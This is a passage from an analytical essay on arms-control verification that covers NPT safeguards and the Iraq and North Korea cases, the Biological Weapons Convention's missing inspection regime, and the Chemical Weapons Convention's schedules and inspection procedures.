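| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The times reflect how much work remains before the material is usable in a weapon. Some physicists think the quantities are too large, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium and later designs needed less. The times also leave little margin. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, so a monthly inspection might find the material missing only after the bomb was ready. Safeguards work better as a deterrent than as a timely warning, because a government that diverts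 material has to expect other states to find out before it has built more than one or two bombs.

The IAEA cannot punish violators itself. Its inspectors report to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors, which can refer a violator to the UN Security Council, and the council may impose sanctions or authorise force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The five nuclear-weapon states are also the council's permanent members, so any of them can veto the penalty, a power Baruch had wanted to rule out.

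### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main declared nuclear site, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, and found its reactor fuel in order. But Iraqi scientists were also trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. They relied mainly on calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the Second World War and then mostly abandoned. Western governments were instead watching for purchases of more modern equipment.

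After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered the programme within months. They later learned that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also planned to take highly enriched uranium out of its safeguarded reactor fuel and make a single bomb before an inspection could expose the diversion, but the war interrupted that plan too.

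The accounting had therefore been correct but had covered only what Iraq declared. Mayhew and colleagues distinguish the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. Inspectors also had to check completeness in South Africa, which built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. Its government wanted to be believed and gave the IAEA access "any time, anywhere", which let inspectors reconstruct the programme's history and satisfy themselves that nothing remained. A government with something to hide would not make the same offer, so the agency needed a legal right to look beyond what a state declared.

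The result was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can adopt in addition to its safeguards agreement. The state must then report on its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can go beyond the declared plants, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs, since a few specks of dust may show that someone has enriched uranium nearby. States must also give inspectors multiple-entry visas, because a government could otherwise delay an inspection by processing visas slowly. The protocol allows "managed access", which means a host can cover equipment or restrict some measurements to protect commercial secrets.

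More than 140 states have brought an additional protocol into force, but the NPT does not require them to. This brings back the selection effect, because a government with a secret programme can decline a protocol and still be a party in good standing. Refusal is also weak evidence of a secret programme, because states such as Brazil have declined for political reasons.

### Article X and North Korea

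Article X gives each party the right to withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events", related to the subject of the treaty, have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must notify all other parties and the Security Council three months in advance and state what the events are. As under the ABM Treaty, the withdrawing party judges its own reasons. The notice to the Security Council is meant to give other governments a chance to respond. Three months is far too short to build an enrichment plant, but a party that already has separated plutonium would have ample time to turn it into a bomb.

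North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but put off its safeguards agreement until 1992. The IAEA's analysis of samples from the Yongbyon nuclear complex then suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked for a special inspection of two sites where it suspected the waste from this work was stored. North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal. This time the notice period worked as its drafters had intended. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, the United States opened talks, and on 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea "suspended" it. Under a 1994 agreement, it froze its reactor and let inspectors monitor about 8,000 spent fuel rods.

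That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, claiming that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993.

Several governments rejected this reasoning. The Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but has no rule for suspending a notice and resuming it ten years later. If the 1993 notice had lapsed, North Korea had to give a new one and could not have left before 10 April 2003. Others doubted that a state already violating its safeguards agreement could use Article X to escape the consequences. The parties never settled the matter. At their meeting in the spring of 2003, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate so that they would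 not have to decide whether it was still a member.

The legal argument had little practical effect. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003, and the council did nothing. North Korea reprocessed the fuel rods and tested a bomb in October 2006. Only then did the council impose sanctions and demand that North Korea retract its withdrawal.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, notes in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* that no state other than North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first fifty years, and that no state has made nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The second claim is true only in a narrow sense, because North Korea produced the plutonium in its spent fuel rods while it was a party to the treaty. Inspectors monitored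 those rods for eight years, until North Korea was ready to use the material.

From 2004 Germany, France and later the European Union proposed ways to stop other states from doing the same. Under these proposals, a state that left would remain answerable for violations it had committed as a party, and would have to return, dismantle or keep under safeguards whatever it had acquired for peaceful purposes. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed in Resolution 1887 that a state remains answerable for violations committed before it left. It also encouraged exporters to write contracts that would let them reclaim nuclear goods from a buyer that ended its safeguards agreement.

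Many non-aligned states objected that these proposals would restrict a right granted by Article X, which only an amendment could do. The proposals would also be hard to carry out, because a supplier cannot ship home a reactor that has run for ten years or take back what its engineers have learned. North Korea had built its plutonium reactor itself from a public British design, so a right of return would have recovered very little. A duty to keep safeguards on everything made during membership would have covered the fuel rods, but North Korea had already expelled the inspectors. The proposals would do little to stop a state that had decided to accept sanctions, but they are still worth having because they would take away a departing state's claim to be acting lawfully and give hesitant governments grounds for sanctions.

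### Did the treaty prevent anything?

In the 1960s many officials expected twenty or more nuclear powers within a few decades. There are nine today. The treaty may be part of the reason, but most of the states that joined had no bomb programme to give up.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the treaty's effect from the selection effect. Each of their observations covered one country in one year. They used each country's observable features to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the NPT, then paired similar observations in which one country was a party and the other was not. In the matched sample, they estimated that the chance of a state pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-parties, almost six times the 1.14 per cent for parties.

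CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but expresses doubt that any such method can settle the question. Of 13 earlier quantitative studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few countries have ever tried to build a bomb, and those that did kept it secret, so the result can depend on the start dates assigned to one or two programmes. A more basic problem is that matching can account only for what researchers can observe, and governments that want the bomb have good reason to hide their intentions.

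Some invented numbers illustrate how much more common a hidden desire for the bomb would have to be among non-parties to explain the whole gap. Suppose the treaty has no effect, and that states that secretly want the bomb pursue it in 10 per cent of years, while all others do so in 1 per cent. To produce the two estimates, states that want the bomb would have to account for about 63 per cent of the non-party observations but less than 2 per cent of the party observations. That is a very large difference between countries that look alike in the data, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's own tests likewise suggest that only a large hidden factor could reverse their finding.

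However, such a difference might arise if governments joined just after losing interest in nuclear weapons. South Africa joined after dismantling its weapons, and Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s after winding down their nuclear rivalry. In these cases restraint began before membership, so a comparison could overstate the treaty's effect. The treaty may still have made the change harder to reverse. CSIS describes a government that inherits membership and regrets it. To build a bomb, it would have to deceive inspectors or expel them, and expelling them would warn every rival.

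American alliances may also explain why some countries did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build them, but American protection reduced their need for them. Both hesitated for years before ratifying the NPT in the mid-1970s, and neither built a bomb in the meantime. But an alliance cannot explain why Sweden, which was neutral and had seriously studied building a bomb, gave up the idea.

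American pressure explains some of the cases that protection does not. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while trying to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, which would have given it a route to a bomb. It dropped the purchase early the next year after Washington threatened the relationship on which its defence depended. The United States also stopped suspected weapons work in Taiwan, which had ratified the treaty in 1970. Membership alone had not restrained either government, but it probably made the American demands easier to justify, since Washington was asking both to honour a promise they had already made. Such private threats are hard to include in a statistical model because the evidence may stay in closed archives for decades.

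Export controls may also have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making them harder to build. In 1974 India, a non-party, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common rules for nuclear sales and apply them through national law. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program, the group began controlling dual-use equipment such as precision machine tools. It also made comprehensive safeguards a general condition for selling reactors and nuclear fuel to non-nuclear-weapon states. This strengthened the bargain, because a state that stayed out of the NPT now had to give up most nuclear trade or accept the same inspections.

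The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty of its own and decides by consensus. In 2008 it exempted India from its safeguards condition, which gave India access to civilian nuclear trade without joining the NPT or giving up its weapons. Smugglers have also evaded the controls, as when a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Controls like these delay a weapons programme, and how much they achieve depends on whether anyone uses the delay to persuade the buyer to abandon it.

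These explanations overlap too much for anyone to say how much each contributed. Exporters made safeguards a condition of sale, and the United States used the treaty to justify its pressure. The case histories support Fuhrmann and Lupu's view that membership restrained some states, but they do not justify a figure as exact as six times. They also suggest that the treaty works best on governments that depend on others for security or technology, whereas North Korea had already learned to do without most outside help.

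### The 2026 Review Conference

Diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks in the spring of 2026 to review the treaty. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus on the final document and he would not put it to a decision. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a major obstacle was a sentence in paragraph 15 of the draft saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats who spoke anonymously said the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities.

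The negotiators had already cut a lot from the text to try to reach agreement. Geo News reports that the last draft dropped an earlier reference to Iran's non-compliance, all expressions of concern about North Korea's programme, and a direct call on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without a final document. The parties last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even if they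 cannot ignore them. This might make agreement easier, but a document that left out the most serious current cases would be less valuable.

Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Russia's foreign ministry said the lack of a final document was no tragedy, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). Russia has a point legally, because the treaty stays in force and safeguards continue without a final document.

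The attacks on Iran raise a more serious problem for the bargain. A state under safeguards tells the IAEA where its nuclear plants are, and Coe and Vaynman worry that an enemy could use such information to attack. American and Israeli intelligence already knew about Iran's plants, so the attackers may not have needed the agency's information. Other governments could still conclude that safeguards offer little protection from attack, and be slower to accept wider inspections. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found the parties still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses six months after the conference.

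## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons for every party but does not provide for inspections. The NPT, by contrast, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and provides for inspections in most of the others.

The negotiators deliberately left inspection out of the Convention. In 1969 Britain drafted a treaty that would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons. President Nixon renounced these weapons that November, partly because his advisers thought them slow and unreliable compared with the nuclear weapons the United States already had. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory, and the text the two superpowers agreed on in 1971 left out the British provision for investigations.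 The United States accepted this because it did not want biological weapons itself and so expected to lose little if another state cheated.

### A ban on purposes

Under Article I, parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The article does not list banned organisms. A laboratory may keep a small culture of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but it breaks the treaty if it grows far more than vaccine work could need.

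Scientists had barely begun to splice genes in 1972, but the article covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes organisms that someone edits or builds from scratch. A list of banned germs would have needed constant amendment. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) argues that the convention already obliges governments to prevent the misuse of synthetic DNA, and that parties could confirm this at a review conference without renegotiating the treaty.

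But purpose is hard to inspect. The article also doesn't mention research, and it permits defensive work. A laboratory that designs vaccines or detectors may need to study what an attacker could do, and some of that study looks like preparation for an attack.

In September 2001, the New York Times revealed that American government scientists had built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet. Critics called the project a violation because the exception for protective purposes applies to germs and toxins but does not appear in the ban on delivery devices. Officials replied that nobody had designed the copy for hostile use. The convention has no body that could rule on the dispute.

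Work that the convention permits can also arm someone acting without any government's authorisation. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory had sent them, but he died before any trial.

### Consultation, complaint and annual reports

A party that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V. Cuba did so in 1997, when it accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft. The parties met in Geneva and could not agree on what had happened.

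Article VI allows a complaint to the UN Security Council, and parties must cooperate with any investigation the council starts. But the accused state or its ally may have a veto. No state used the article until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity. The council rejected the charge (Littlewood and Lentzos, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2024), and only Russia and China voted for an inquiry.

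The Secretary-General can investigate alleged use under a separate UN procedure, which does not cover secret production. In October 2026 Russia and 17 other states, including China and Iran, asked for a review of the procedure's rules, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The core principles and procedures have not changed since the General Assembly approved them in 1990, although experts updated the technical appendices in 2007. A review could modernise the procedures, but governments could also use it to restrict the Secretary-General's power to open an inquiry.

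In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange annual reports, called confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-security laboratories, defence programmes and unusual outbreaks of disease, but they have no legal duty to submit them. The support unit's 2025 annual report, cited in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, records 113 submissions, 74 of them restricted from public view. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, puts the membership at 189. On those figures, about 60 per cent of the parties submit reports, and only 39, or about one in five, make them public.

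Nobody has the job of checking whether the reports are true. The convention's Implementation Support Unit began with three staff in 2006, and the 2022 review conference added a fourth post. The organisation that inspects chemical plants under a separate treaty employs about 500 people.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of three governments named in the convention to keep its official texts. It ratified the convention in 1975, two years after its leaders began a large expansion of their biological weapons programme. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, its deputy head in the late 1980s, later estimated that Biopreparat had employed more than 30,000 people and the whole programme, including the defence ministry's laboratories, about 60,000. The programme continued until at least 1992.

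Other governments had an early warning in April 1979, when an outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. In March 1980 the United States asked for an explanation under Article V, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some prominent American scientists still found this plausible in the late 1980s. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. American and Russian researchers then found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military compound on one day in early April 1979.

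The annual reports did not help either. The Soviet Union submitted them from 1987, while the programme was running.

The breakthrough came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme from the inside. Alibek followed him to the West in 1992 and supplied much more information. The British and American governments raised Pasechnik's evidence privately with President Gorbachev in 1990 rather than take it to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The Soviet government eventually agreed to let British and American specialists see four Biopreparat sites.

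### Would inspectors have caught it?

The specialists arrived in January 1991 and saw equipment and capacity that did not fit the civilian work their hosts described. They left convinced that the programme was offensive, which their hosts denied. The visitors had strong grounds for suspicion but had found no weapon, and a determined government could explain away each observation separately.

Soviet officials visited American sites in return that December. Alibek, who was in the group, later wrote that he had expected to find an American weapons programme and came home persuaded that there was none. Many of his colleagues had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Because the treaty had no provision for inspection, the United States had had no good way to show that it was complying.

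In April 1992 Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work, and in September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a further round of visits, known as the trilateral process. The visits would begin with non-military sites in all three countries and then extend to military ones. British and American teams visited more Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams went to sites in the United States and Britain. One of the American sites was a Pfizer plant in Indiana that the US Army had built during the Second World War to produce biological weapons. Pfizer's later use of the plant to make antibiotics was innocent, but the plant's history was enough to make it look suspicious.

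The process broke down over access to military sites and had lapsed by the later 1990s. Russia never let the foreign teams into its main military biological laboratories. The US government has continued to accuse Russia of keeping an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

The visits suggest that routine inspection would have put the Soviet programme at risk without reliably exposing it. The 1991 team knew which buildings to ask for because Pasechnik had told British intelligence about them. Without a defector, inspectors would have started from Soviet declarations, which would have left out the military sites and described the others as civilian. Still, the programme's managers would have had to keep up civilian appearances through repeated visits to dozens of places over seventeen years. Inspection might have led them to build less, or to confine the work to fewer closed military sites.

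Iraq is a harder test, because it had lost a war and the UN inspectors there had far greater powers than any treaty would provide. They began inspecting its biological sites in 1991. Iraq admitted to producing biological weapons agents only in July 1995, after inspectors found imports that the needs of its hospitals and laboratories could not explain. That August, after a senior official defected, it also admitted to having put the agents into weapons. The inspectors found the programme, but it took them four years, and they relied as much on trade records as on what they saw in laboratories.

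### The protocol that failed in 2001

The Soviet revelations persuaded many governments that the convention needed verification. In 1991 the parties asked a group of experts to study possible ways to verify compliance. The experts examined 21 measures and reported in 1993 that no single one would be enough, but that some combinations could strengthen confidence. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete text of about 200 pages.

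His draft would have required parties to declare their most relevant sites, such as biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited randomly selected declared sites to check that the declarations were plausible. If a party suspected a violation, it could have requested an investigation at any site, declared or not. Managed access would have applied to the visits.

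On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected both the draft and the approach behind it. He argued that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter a state that wanted these weapons, and would put American biodefence work and companies' confidential information at risk. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, he was claiming that biology has severe detection and disclosure problems.

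A hypothetical example shows how serious the detection problem can be. Suppose the parties declare 1,000 sites, five of which hide weapons work, and a visit arouses suspicion at 60 per cent of the weapons sites and 5 per cent of the innocent ones. Inspectors will then suspect three weapons sites and about fifty innocent ones, so roughly 94 per cent of their suspicions will be wrong. If they revisit the suspected sites and the chances stay the same, they will be left with about two weapons sites and two or three innocent ones. That is much better, but it assumes that an innocent site that aroused suspicion once is no more likely than other innocent sites to arouse it again. This may not hold, because the cause of suspicion can persist between visits, as the Pfizer plant's history would have.

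An inspector's sample could also have revealed a strain of bacteria, or a way of growing it, that a drug company had spent years developing. American companies lobbied hard against routine visits. The biodefence projects that became public about six weeks after Mahley's speech suggest that the US government had its own reasons for avoiding such visits.

Supporters of the protocol replied that Mahley was asking too much of it. They had never expected a short visit to prove a site innocent. They wanted the protocol to force a violator to make false declarations that outsiders could compare with intelligence, and to give governments a lawful way to demand access when they had suspicions like those about Sverdlovsk. Several European governments had held practice visits and found that hosts could protect commercial secrets. Chemical companies already accepted inspection. Some critics added that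 American negotiators had spent years limiting the visits and then complained that the protocol was too weak to catch anyone.

I find the supporters' argument stronger on investigations than on random visits.

Random visits would mostly have gone to laboratories that were obeying the ban and would have exposed some of their secrets, whereas an investigation would have gone where a government already had evidence. No procedure for such an investigation existed in 1979.

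The American refusal ended the talks, though American support might not have been enough to save the text. Several other governments, including China, Iran and Pakistan, still had objections, many about export controls. At the review conference that December, the United States also proposed to end the negotiators' mandate, and the parties could save the meeting only by suspending it for a year.

### The Working Group, 2022 to 2026

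The parties did not seriously return to verification until December 2022, when they set up a Working Group on strengthening the convention. According to Littlewood and Lentzos, the group's mandate covers seven subjects and allows for "possible legally binding measures", and the group was given 60 working days over four years. They also report a basic disagreement between governments that want a binding agreement with compulsory inspections and those that want a set of measures each state can choose to join.

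The group hoped to finish in December 2025 but did not. Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that was to act on its report, as The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* recounts. The group met again in February and August 2026. By the end of August, delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the group decides by consensus, so one government can still block the whole report, in which case no government has to honour the parts already agreed. On the first day of the August session, delegates reopened paragraphs that they had accepted in informal talks.

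The draft would create one body to review new science and another to help poorer states with peaceful biology. It would also give the support unit a larger role, although delegates left the number of new staff blank in February (CBW Events, 2026). On verification, after four years of work, the draft would set up a further working group to discuss possible measures. A facilitator proposed topics from Article I: prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery, according to a United Nations transcript. The United States has questioned whether the results could be legally binding.

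Export controls remain the hardest dispute. In Article X, the parties promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, much as NPT parties do for nuclear energy. Some importing states want a way to challenge a refusal to sell, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale might help someone build a weapon. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) found progress in August on the scientific body but little on this question. Russia and Iran have raised the most objections in recent sessions. The United States has opposed letting non-parties, such as the European Union, pay into an assistance fund.

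The group's last session was set for 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference was to follow in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

### Artificial intelligence and synthetic biology

The United States had seemed to change its position in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant". He advises other parties to treat the speech as a political opening and not to dwell on its technical weaknesses.

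Little followed. The Trench reports that the United States gave the Working Group no paper on the proposal. At a lunchtime event in Geneva that December, Thomas DiNanno of the State Department said AI could help with tasks such as filling in annual reports, flagging worrying research and screening DNA orders. He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not explain how, and he did not mention AI in his closing call for new thinking on verification. In August 2026 the United States and Germany held another event, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed as "Strengthening BWC Implementation with AI Tools", a title that no longer mentioned verification.

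Software could still be useful without inspections. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests a voluntary one-year trial in which a system would compare annual reports with scientific papers, patents and purchases, and human analysts would decide whether to ask a government for an explanation. But most of the annual reports are restricted. A system that relied on public data would raise the most questions about the most open states, because secretive states would give it little to examine.

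Synthetic biology makes detection even harder. Laboratories can now order DNA built from a digital sequence, and researchers have used such methods to recreate several viruses, including the one that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. Many companies check orders against lists of dangerous organisms, but Berman points out that AI can help design harmful sequences that are on no list, and that benchtop machines let laboratories make DNA themselves. A government that can make an agent on demand also has less need to keep a stockpile that inspectors could find.

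Governments can impose checks on the companies that sell DNA and the machines that make it, as they do on exporters of nuclear equipment. Berman wants a binding agreement that would make sellers screen both orders and customers. If that proves impossible, she suggests that the governments of the largest markets make screening a condition of access. Screening would do more to stop a small group than to stop a government with its own laboratories.

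### Is there a taboo?

No government today openly claims to have biological weapons or a right to build them, whereas nuclear powers display their missiles in public. CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit for biological weapons not spreading as widely as many people feared. This is difficult to confirm because some governments might have gone without the weapons anyway. The United States gave up its programme before the treaty existed, and many other governments may never have wanted a weapon that is hard to control and could infect their own population.

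The strongest evidence against a taboo is that the Soviet programme grew after the Soviet Union joined the convention. South Africa also ran a secret programme in the 1980s while a party. More recent accusations are harder to judge. The Washington Times (2025) reported a State Department finding that nobody had verified the dismantling of a Chinese programme that lasted until at least the late 1980s. China denies ever having had one, and the convention gives neither government a way to settle the dispute.

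The convention's stable membership is weak evidence that its parties comply. No party has ever withdrawn, including North Korea, which has been a party since 1987 and which the United States accuses of having biological weapons. North Korea left the NPT after disputes over inspection, but the BWC has no inspectors, so North Korea has little to gain by leaving it.

Once the Soviet programme was known, the ban gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for demanding answers. Yeltsin's April 1992 order presented the end of offensive work as meeting Russia's international obligations. But Russia badly needed Western help at the time, so the treaty was probably not the main reason for the order.

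Secrecy also creates problems for a violator. A government that hides its biological weapons cannot use them to deter anyone, and it must trust thousands of employees to keep the secret. The Soviet government hid its program for more than a decade, until Pasechnik defected.

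## The Chemical Weapons Convention: declarations and inspections inside an industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, after 65 states had ratified it. Like the BWC, it bans a whole class of weapons for every party, but it also has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW's inspectors have a harder job than the IAEA's in one respect, because few countries have large nuclear plants, whereas almost every industrial country has factories that could make a poison gas or its ingredients. Most of those factories make ordinary goods such as dyes, plastics and pesticides.

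### A general rule and three lists

The ban is broad. Article II defines as a chemical weapon any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient used to make one) "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also fit the permitted purpose. A waterworks can therefore hold tonnes of chlorine, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when an air force loads it into a cylinder to drop on a town. Bombs and shells designed to release poison count as chemical weapons even when empty.

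Like the BWC's ban on purposes, this rule covers poisons that nobody had invented when the treaty was written, but compliance is hard to inspect. The drafters therefore added three lists of chemicals, called schedules, so that inspectors would know where to look first. They sorted the chemicals by toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial usefulness, according to vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, a copy of the American rules that carry out the treaty. The inspection figures below come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

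| Category | Examples | Output that makes a site liable to routine inspection | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Any declared production site | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes | 10 tonnes a year for most precursors | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 200 tonnes a year | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes a year | 130 |

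A chemical's schedule determines how closely inspectors watch it but does not affect whether anyone may use it as a weapon. The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in secret, were not on any schedule when someone used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The attack still violated the convention, and in 2019 the parties agreed to add Novichoks to Schedule 1.

The treaty covers the sites in the last row because a plant that makes many products in batches might be able to switch to a weapons ingredient, even if it has never handled a scheduled chemical. There are roughly 4,000 such sites. At 130 inspections a year, the average site would be inspected about once in thirty years. The OPCW chooses sites partly at random, so no company can rule out an inspection soon. But routine inspections alone would be unlikely to catch a government that secretly used one of these plants.

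### From declaration to report

A hypothetical plant makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. Most of it goes into inks and dyes, but thiodiglycol is also a precursor of mustard gas. The company reports its output to the national authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW. By the end of March, the government declares what the plant made, used and sold in the previous year, and by early November it declares what the plant expects to do in the coming year. These declarations depend on a national law that obliges companies to report. In November 2025, 62 of the 193 parties still had no law to carry out the convention or had only part of one, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

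The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, also requires the government to report how much of each Schedule 2 chemical the country imports from and exports to every other country. The OPCW can then compare one country's exports with another's imports. A mismatch may mean that somebody diverted a shipment, or only that two customs offices recorded it differently.

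After a first inspection, the government and the OPCW have 90 days to conclude a facility agreement, according to Acts Online's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a South African copy of the same text. The agreement settles practical matters, such as which areas inspectors will see. For later visits, the OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice. The managers first brief the inspectors on the site and its safety rules. The inspectors then have up to 96 hours to check that the plant makes no Schedule 1 chemicals, that its output matches the declaration and that nobody has diverted any thiodiglycol.

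Inspectors walk along the production lines to see whether the vessels, pipes and ventilation suit the declared product. They also check the plant's records by material accounting, as nuclear inspectors do, though the results are less precise than those for plutonium because some of the product leaves with the waste. Inspectors are allowed to take samples but seldom do, and the OPCW planned only six sampling missions for 2025.

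Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors give the host their preliminary findings. The host can comment on the final report, which reaches the OPCW's director-general within 30 days. If something is still unclear, the director-general asks the government to explain. The matter goes to the Executive Council, a body of 41 states, only if the answer is unsatisfactory. The procedure is lighter for plants that make unscheduled chemicals. Inspectors have up to 24 hours on site, and there is no facility agreement unless the host asks for one, according to Acts Online.

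### How companies came to accept inspectors

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and Western companies had sold it some of the ingredients. This embarrassed the chemical industry, which also preferred one set of international rules to a different export law in each country. In 1989, government and company representatives from more than sixty countries met in Canberra. Trade associations then advised the treaty's negotiators on what inspectors would need to see and what a company could reasonably keep from them.

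Governments also tested inspections before settling the rules. From 1988, many ran trials at their own civilian plants. Inspectors could often reach a judgement from a plant's layout and records without learning the temperatures or catalysts that gave the company its advantage. Britain ran similar trials at sensitive military sites and found that well-prepared hosts could protect most of their secrets.

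The military trials mattered because in 1984 the United States had proposed inspections anywhere, at short notice and with no right of refusal. Critics suspected that it expected the Soviet Union to reject the proposal. When Moscow accepted the principle in 1987, American officials began to worry about their own secret sites. Managed access let both governments keep the principle while protecting such sites.

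Under the convention's managed-access rules, a host may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to pick a few rooms at random instead of entering all of them. It may also limit chemical analysis to what is relevant to the treaty. The OPCW's instruments can compare a sample with a library of treaty-relevant chemicals and show only matches. This keeps a company's new product secret, but it also misses any new poison that is not in the library. A host that restricts access must try to demonstrate its compliance in some other way. Under the manual from India's National Authority CWC, the officers who escort inspectors are responsible for both protecting the plant's confidential information and clearing up the inspectors' doubts.

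Such filters are harder to apply to living strains of bacteria, which may be one reason why drug companies fought the BWC's protocol.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

Routine inspectors visit only declared sites. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any party may also request a challenge inspection of any location in another party's territory, declared or not, and the host must admit the team. The requesting state must explain its evidence. The host learns of the request at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.

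The Executive Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. That takes 31 of the 41 members, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 decline to stop it. The accuser and the accused may not vote, so if both sit on the council, nine others are enough. If each inspection instead needed a majority in favour, an accused state could block one with the support of far fewer members.

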